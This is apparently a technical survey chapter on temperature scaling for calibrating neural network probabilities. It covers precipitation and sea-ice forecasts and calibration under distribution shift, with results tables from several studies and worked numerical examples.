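The ranked probability score needs no bins, and its errors cannot cancel. It sums, over all thresholds, the squared difference between the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold and the outcome, which is 1 if the threshold was exceeded and 0 if not. It is a proper score, but Kurki and colleagues report neither it nor the NLL.

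### The results

They compared one temperature with local temperature scaling, which predicts a temperature for every cell, and with selective scaling, which softens forecasts only in cells that a classifier flags as likely mistakes. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall for rain of at least 1 mm per hour, and higher is better. All values are averages over lead times.

| Correction | Learned parameters | F1 | ETCE | Change in ETCE |
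|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.565 | 0.079 | – |
| One temperature | 1 | 0.565 | 0.080 | +1.0% |
| One per cell, without lead time | 2,107 | 0.573 | 0.096 | +21.3% |
| One per cell, with lead time | 2,143 | 0.564 | 0.082 | +3.6% |
| Selective scaling, small network | 3,254 | 0.564 | 0.060 | −23.5% |
| Selective scaling, SegFormer | 3,728,550 | 0.567 | 0.062 | −21.6% |

An ETCE of 0.079 means that the forecast chances were off by about 8 percentage points on average over the bins and thresholds. Scaling with one temperature barely changed this error. Selective scaling cut it to 6 points and reduced it at every lead time, most of all where the forecast chance was high. Replacing selective scaling's small network with a SegFormer more than a thousand times larger brought no improvement, and an even larger SegFormer lowered the ETCE by only about 1.3% compared with the small network.

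The comparison is slightly unfair to the per-cell temperatures, because the network that predicts them trained on only 1,000 maps, while selective scaling's classifier trained on 110,000. Local temperature scaling had also done badly on small calibration sets in segmentation, so it might have done better here with more data. More data would probably not have helped the single temperature, since 1,000 maps contain about four million cells. That should be plenty for fitting one parameter, even if neighbouring cells are strongly dependent.

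The study is also a short workshop paper about one model, with no repeated runs. The difference of 0.001 between using no correction and using one temperature is too small to show that scaling did harm. Selective scaling gave a much larger gain, but nobody outside the company can check it on the same model.

### Why one temperature didn't help

Kurki and colleagues don't explain the failure or report the fitted temperature, so the explanations below are inferences from their results and from how the method works.

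First, the fit and the score weight the cells differently. For a threshold of 1.5 mm per hour, Kurki and colleagues plot three bins, with forecast chances of 5 to 10%, 45 to 50% and 85 to 90%. In all three, the rain exceeded the threshold less often than forecast. If there were only two classes, above and below the threshold, the low bin would need a temperature below 1 to lower its chances, and the high bin would need a temperature above 1. As with road and boundary pixels, a fit by NLL would favour the larger group.

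Suppose that 99% of cells are nearly dry and 1% are rainy:

| | Nearly dry cells | Rainy cells |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cells | 99% | 1% |
| Forecast chance of exceeding the threshold | 1.8% | 88.1% |
| Observed frequency | 1.0% | 70.0% |
| Best temperature for these cells alone | 0.87 | 2.36 |
| Forecast chance at the fitted temperature, 0.89 | 1.1% | 90.4% |

The fitted temperature lowers the NLL from 0.0648 to 0.0632 and the calibration error weighted by number of cells from 1.0 to 0.3 points. But forecasts for the rainy cells, which were already 18 points too high, are now 20 points too high, and the average gap with equal weights rises from 9.4 to 10.3 points. One temperature may therefore have improved the forecasts as measured by NLL without changing the ETCE.

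Forecasts of record heat show the same conflict on real data, with a different kind of correction. In *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026) recalibrated forecasts for 6,693 land cells worldwide from WeatherNext 2, an AI weather model, by fitting a normal distribution to the recent relation between forecasts and outcomes. For forecasts one to seven days ahead, the average error of the whole distribution of daily maximum temperature fell from 0.964 to 0.687 °C. Before the correction, the model forecast 0.37 times as many record-breaking days as occurred, and afterwards 1.97 times as many. At one standard deviation above the old record, the corrected forecasts predicted 6.7 times too many. A separate correction fitted only to the chance of breaking the record had a Brier score for records close to that of a much more elaborate method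 trained with extra weight on extremes. So a user who cares about one rare event may do best to calibrate its probability directly.

Lead time is the second likely cause. Adding it as an input to the per-cell temperatures lowered their ETCE from 0.096 to 0.082 and required only 36 more parameters. The lead time sets a multiplier and an added constant for the signals inside the small network, so cells with the same logits can get different temperatures one hour and four hours ahead. Other weather models also need corrections that change with lead time. In *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), the new model's forecasts were well calibrated for the first two hours, but at longer lead times the ensemble's forecasts were too similar. *Xaurora* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a global weather model, whose raw ensemble varied too little mainly at short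 lead times. A correction that depended on the variable, the spatial scale and the lead time improved those short-range forecasts most, by up to 15%.

The simplest fix would be to fit a separate temperature for each lead time, which Kurki and colleagues did not test. This would address only the second cause, because wet and dry cells would still share a temperature.

A third difficulty is that the effect of temperature depends on how finely the designers divided rainfall into classes. A higher temperature evens out the class probabilities, so it moves the chance of exceeding a threshold towards the share of classes above it. If a cell has a 60% chance of being dry and a 40% chance of rain, and rain is a single class, $T = 2$ raises the chance of rain to 45%. If the model divides rain into four equally likely classes, the same temperature raises the total chance of rain to 62%. With 12 classes,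 most of them presumably for wet conditions, softening a forecast can add rain to dry cells, even though the model already forecasts too much rain. Scaling can also change a yes-or-no forecast of rain, even though it can't change the most likely class.

Shifting the log-odds by a constant would suit a model that forecasts too much rain everywhere. In the example with two groups, subtracting 0.6 from the log-odds of exceeding the threshold would correct the dry cells and lower the rainy cells from 88% to 80%, improving both. Vector scaling includes such constants, but Kurki and colleagues did not try it.

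Some evidence for this comes from another problem with ordered classes. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, asked language models to predict the star rating of a review or the sentiment of a spoken passage from its text. The models erred in a consistent direction. On Amazon reviews, for instance, the true ratings tended to be higher than the predicted ones. The table gives their main model's test NLL on music reviews with five ratings and on speech with seven levels of sentiment.

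| Correction | Music, 20 labels | Music, 200 labels | Speech, 20 labels | Speech, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.339 | 1.339 | 5.806 | 5.806 |
| One temperature | 0.693 | 0.544 | 1.682 | 1.662 |
| Vector scaling | 0.907 | 0.438 | 1.729 | 1.283 |
| CORDIAL | 0.473 | 0.420 | 1.330 | 1.172 |

CORDIAL combines several standard calibrators with a five-parameter correction that can shift probability up or down the scale, and it did best throughout. A single temperature beat vector scaling with 20 labels but did clearly worse with 200, which were enough to estimate vector scaling's constants. A rainfall model has far more than 200 labelled cells, so it could easily provide enough data to fit a correction of this kind.

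### Other gridded forecasts

IceNet, a sea-ice model, used temperature scaling four years before Kurki and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier use of post-hoc calibration for neural weather models. Andersson, Hosking and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Seasonal Arctic sea ice forecasting with probabilistic deep learning*. It forecasts monthly ice cover up to six months ahead on a grid of 25 km cells, using three ordered classes: open water (at most 15% ice), marginal ice, and full ice (at least 80%). It averages the probabilities of 25 networks.

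They fitted the temperatures by minimising cross-entropy on the years 2012 to 2017, first one for each network, shared by all lead times, and then six for the averaged forecast, one for each lead time. The second stage makes sense because averaging networks that disagree lowers the confidence, so the average can be underconfident even when each network is calibrated. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports this problem in ensemble forecasts of El Niño and finds that temperature scaling corrects it well.

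On the test years, 2018 to 2020, IceNet's probability of more than 15% ice was almost perfectly calibrated, while a leading physics-based model predicted ice too often at every probability level. Because that is the chance of exceeding a threshold, the result tests the property that the ETCE measures, but for only one threshold and with all six lead times pooled. Andersson and colleagues credit the averaging and the temperatures together for the calibration, so the result doesn't show how much the temperatures contributed. They also noticed that scaling could move the chance of ice across 50%, but found that this hardly affected accuracy.

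IceNet's task was easier in some respects. It has three classes instead of 12, and its 15% threshold separates two common conditions instead of picking out rare ones. Training also excluded cells where ice never occurs in a given month, which kept these trivial cells from dominating the loss. If the temperature fit excluded them too, it would have avoided much of the kind of imbalance that precipitation grids have between dry and rainy cells.

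*Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) reports that local temperature scaling lowered a forecasting model's ECE at all six lead times without reducing its F1 scores. This result may differ from Vaisala's because the model or calibration data was different. The metric could also explain the difference, because a correction can lower the ordinary ECE without improving the rare forecasts of heavy rain.

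## Data that differ from the calibration set

A temperature fitted on the calibration set also suits later data if they come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues assumed. In practice the distribution can change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or clouds cover the ground that a satellite photographs. Accuracy usually falls on such data, and the old temperature stays right only if the logits shrink enough for confidence to fall by the same amount.

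The earlier classifier gives every input the logits (4, 0, 0). It was right on 80% of the calibration data, so the fit gave $T = 1.92$ and a confidence of 0.80. Suppose that on new data its logits don't change, but it is right only 50% of the time, with errors split evenly between the other two classes.

| Temperature | Confidence | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.965 | 0.50 | 2.04 |
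| 1.92 (right for the old data) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| 5.77 (right for the new data) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.04 |

The old temperature is much better than no scaling, but it leaves the confidence 30 points too high and the NLL above the 1.10 of a uniform guess. For any logits, the old temperature is too low if the logits stay the same and the model makes more mistakes. At the fitted temperature, the average expected logit equals the average true-class logit. More mistakes lower the true-class average but don't change the expected average at the old temperature, so the best $\beta$ is lower. If the top logit had instead shrunk from 4 to 1.33, the old temperature would give a confidence of 0.50 and would still be right.

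### Early evidence from corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large test of this problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, and fitted temperatures on ordinary held-out images. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also tested a network that predicts clicks on advertisements in the Criteo dataset, where they created a shift by replacing some of the categorical inputs at random.

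The table shows the ECE, in percent, at the median and 75th percentile of the distorted datasets. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Dropout averages the predictions from 128 runs of one network, with parts of it randomly switched off in each run.

| Data | | No scaling | One temperature | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
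| CIFAR-10 | 75th percentile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 | 17.4 |
| ImageNet | median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet | 75th percentile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 10.9 |
| Criteo | median | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 8.5 |

Temperature scaling helped on distorted images, but the error still grew with the intensity of the distortion. On Criteo, it made the results worse. Ensembles were the most reliable method overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one, while temperature scaling adds almost none.

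### Satellite images under cloud

In the 2019 image tests, a temperature fitted on clean data at least moved confidence in the right direction. More recent evidence shows that it can also do nothing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 frozen image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from everyday photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. They trained a linear classifier on top of each encoder to label land use and similar categories in four datasets. For each dataset, they fitted the temperature on 400 clean images and kept it fixed when they added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Cloud covered about 20% of the image at the lowest level and all of it at the highest.

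Scaling improved calibration on clean images. It did not help at the middle level of cloud:

| | Encoders trained on Earth observation data | General-purpose encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean images | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| ECE, clean images, no scaling | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| ECE, cloud severity 3, no scaling | 40.0% | 24.1% |
| ECE, cloud severity 3, one temperature | 40.3% | 25.1% |

Average accuracy across the 16 encoders fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at this level of cloud. Their average ECE was about 35%, nearly all of it from overconfidence, so their average confidence must have been close to 69%. The logits had shrunk, but far too little to bring confidence down in line with accuracy.

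Scaling did nothing because a model with an ECE of only 3 or 4 points on clean images gets a temperature near 1, which barely changes its confidence on cloudy images. The 2019 image networks were clearly overconfident on clean data, so they got temperatures well above 1, which also helped on distorted images.

At severity 3, scaling raised the ECE for 10 of the 16 encoders and lowered it for six. The largest increase, 6.9 points, was for Swin-Tiny, which had the best calibration on cloudy images before scaling. It was probably underconfident on clean images, so the fit gave it a temperature below 1. This raised its confidence on all images, including cloudy ones, where its confidence was already too high.

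Average NLL improved under cloud even at the highest severity, where average ECE got worse. Almost all of that improvement came from one encoder, Prithvi, whose NLL fell by 4.9. The average change over the other 15 encoders was about zero.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five linear classifiers per encoder. At severity 3 it lowered the ECE by about 4 points for the Earth observation encoders and by less than 1 point for the others, leaving ECEs of about 36% and 23%, respectively. At the highest severity it made Prithvi's calibration worse. The five classifiers received the same features from one frozen encoder, so their predictions on a cloudy image were likely to differ less than those of the separately trained networks of 2019. Sharing the encoder also means the ensemble needs little extra computation, because the encoder runs only once per image.

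Their third method replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that gives a distribution over possible functions instead of a single one. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. But it raised the clean ECE from 3.6% to 10.8%, took longer to train, and gave unstable results until they changed its settings. Temperature scaling could also lower the ECE under heavy cloud and raise it on clean data if the user chose a higher temperature than the one fitted to clean data.

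The difference between the Earth observation encoders and the general-purpose ones may come partly from how their features respond to image corruption. The similarity between features of clean and corrupted images was about 0.82 for the Earth observation encoders and 0.61 for the general-purpose ones, where 1 means that the features keep the same arrangement. If the features barely change, the confidence barely changes either. This is only a correlation, and Panopticon, an encoder with stable features, was among the best calibrated under cloud.

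The clouds were synthetic, and at the highest severity they hid nearly all of the ground. Average accuracy at that severity was 15%, but a calibrated model's average confidence would have been equally low. All the tests used frozen encoders, and fine-tuned ones might behave differently.

### Calibrating on corrupted or unrelated images

If the new data are likely to be harder than the calibration set, one remedy is to make the calibration set harder. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, add random noise to the labelled calibration images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy falls in equal steps from its normal level to chance. They then fit the temperature on the noisy images. The method needs no data from the new conditions, but it assumes that noise affects the logits and the accuracy much as the real change will.

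They tested the result on other distortions, such as rotation and zoom for CIFAR-10 and blur and fog for ImageNet. The table shows the ECE in percent over all strengths of distortion.

| Data, network | No scaling | Fitted on clean images | Fitted on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 32.3 | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 13.5 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
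| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 9.9 |

Fitting the temperature on noisy images worked better than fitting it on clean ones for 9 of the 11 networks tested. The clear failure was VGG-19 on ImageNet, where using noisy images doubled the error. MobileNetV2 was better calibrated with no scaling, and the harm from fitting on clean images again suggests a temperature below 1. Fitting on noisy images also improved calibration on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of familiar objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

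The drawback is that the ECE on clean images returned to about its level before any scaling. The earlier example shows why. If half the data have an accuracy of 80% and half 50%, and the logits are (4, 0, 0) throughout, the fitted temperature is 3.05 and the confidence is 0.65. That is 15 points too low for the clean half and 15 points too high for the other half. The ECE over both halves is zero because the errors cancel within one bin. Tomani and colleagues computed their ECE over all noise strengths together, so some of the gains in the table may come from such cancellation. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function instead of one number, kept its calibration on clean images when they fitted it on noisy ones, but it can change predictions.

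The images added to the calibration set need not resemble the task's own. Roschewitz and colleagues compared calibration methods on eight tasks with real changes in the data, such as new scanners for mammograms and different staining of tissue samples. To each calibration set they added photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the task's own images. With these, plain temperature scaling gave the most consistent results on the changed data, at least as good as a method designed for such changes. A texture belongs to none of the classes, so confident predictions on it presumably push the fitted temperature up. On several tasks, adding the textures raised the calibration error on unchanged data, sometimes substantially.

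The advice differs for ensembles, which the texture images often made worse. The best approach was to scale each network on ordinary calibration data and then average the predictions. This lowers confidence twice, which helped on changed data but worsened calibration on the original data in most tasks. Scaling the average instead had the opposite effect.

### A temperature predicted from the domain

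If labelled data exist for several known conditions, the temperature can vary with them. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, call each condition a domain, for example one hospital or one type of image damage. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature on the labelled data from each domain.
2. Compute the network's features for every calibration input, and use linear regression to predict the temperature of the input's domain from its features.
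3. For a new input, compute its features, predict a temperature and divide the logits by it.

The result is an adaptive temperature, like those described earlier, but it is learned from the temperatures fitted to whole domains. Only the calibration data need domain labels. The table gives the ECE of a ResNet-50, in percent, averaged over domains that were not in the calibration set. The single temperature was fitted to the same calibration domains pooled together.

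| Data | No scaling | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with 15 kinds of damage | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| Microscope images of cells, by experiment | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| Landmark photographs, by contributor | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

The gain was largest on the cell images, where the calibration data came from four experiments and the test data from 14 others. It was small on landmarks. In all three datasets, the method beat a single temperature on more than half of the unseen domains and did slightly worse on the rest. It helped most where the single temperature had done badly. More flexible regressions gave no clear improvement over linear regression.

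The ImageNet test was easier than it sounds because its calibration data included clean images and the mildest and most severe levels of damage, and the unseen domains were the levels in between. Yu and colleagues prove a bound showing that the error on a new domain is small if the method does well on the known domains and the new one resembles a mixture of them. Far outside the range of the known domains, a linear prediction could be badly wrong, and the regression doesn't constrain the temperature to be positive.

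### Fitting without labels from the new data

Often the user has plenty of inputs from the new conditions but no labels for them. One approach is to reuse the old labelled data and give more weight to the examples that resemble the new data. If $p(x)$ is the density of old inputs, $q(x)$ that of new ones and $\ell$ the loss, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,\ell], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

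Importance weighting requires covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the class probabilities for any given input don't. The calibration set must also contain the kinds of inputs found in the new data. If one in ten calibration photographs was taken at night and half of the new ones were, each night photograph in the calibration set gets a weight of 5. If no calibration photographs were taken at night, there are no night examples to weight. Clear satellite images would therefore be little help in calibrating for heavy cloud.

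Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) base their TransCal method on this identity in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*. They train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones by their features. If there are equal numbers of both, an input with a predicted probability of 0.8 of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A few huge weights could dominate the fit, so TransCal raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which it learns along with the temperature. It chooses the temperature that minimises the weighted ECE.

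They tested it on networks that had already adapted to the new data without labels. This adaptation raised both accuracy and ECE. The table shows average ECE in percent on Office-Home (pictures of household objects in four styles, such as clip art and photographs) and on product reviews from four Amazon departments.

| Method | Office-Home | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 26.8 | 16.7 |
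| One temperature from old data | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| TransCal | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| One temperature from labelled new data | 6.2 | 2.2 |

On Office-Home, TransCal closed about a third of the gap in ECE between a temperature fitted on old data and one fitted on labelled new data. An earlier weighting method did worse than ordinary temperature scaling there, with an ECE of 19.8%. TransCal did not help on some pairs of styles. From clip art to art, its ECE was 21.7%, compared with 21.2% for ordinary temperature scaling and 10.0% for a temperature fitted on labelled new data.

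Another approach fits the temperature on new inputs, using the model's own outputs in place of labels. In *Unsupervised Temperature Scaling*, Mozafari, Gomes and colleagues (2019) collect for each class the inputs to which the model gives an unusually high probability of that class. They treat these inputs as members of the class and choose the temperature that minimises the NLL. An input near the boundary between two classes can count towards both.

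In 6 of 11 tests, fitting without labels gave a lower ECE than fitting with them. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 1.7% without labels and 6.0% with them. The labelled fits are doubtful, however. They used 20% of the test images, or 2,000 for CIFAR-10, which should bring the NLL within about 0.0003 of its minimum, yet the unlabelled method's NLL for the VGG-16 was 0.033 lower. For a DenseNet-100 on CIFAR-10, the unlabelled method raised the ECE from 2.6% to 3.2%, while fitting with labels lowered it to 0.6%.

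The method also doesn't address changes in the data, because Mozafari and colleagues assume that the new inputs have the same distribution as the training data. If the model starts to make confident mistakes, its predictions alone aren't enough to detect them.

A label-free method most needs an estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the new data. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) uses such an estimate to correct frozen networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and warns that the correction is only as reliable as the estimate. Under the rule of Clarté and colleagues, which matches average confidence to accuracy, an accuracy estimate that is 10 points too high makes the average confidence 10 points too high as well.

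Refitting the temperature on a small labelled sample of the new data avoids these assumptions, at least until the data change again. In the example at the start of this section, the old temperature left the confidence 30 points too high. A temperature fitted on 50 labelled examples of the new data would typically leave it about 7 points too high or too low.
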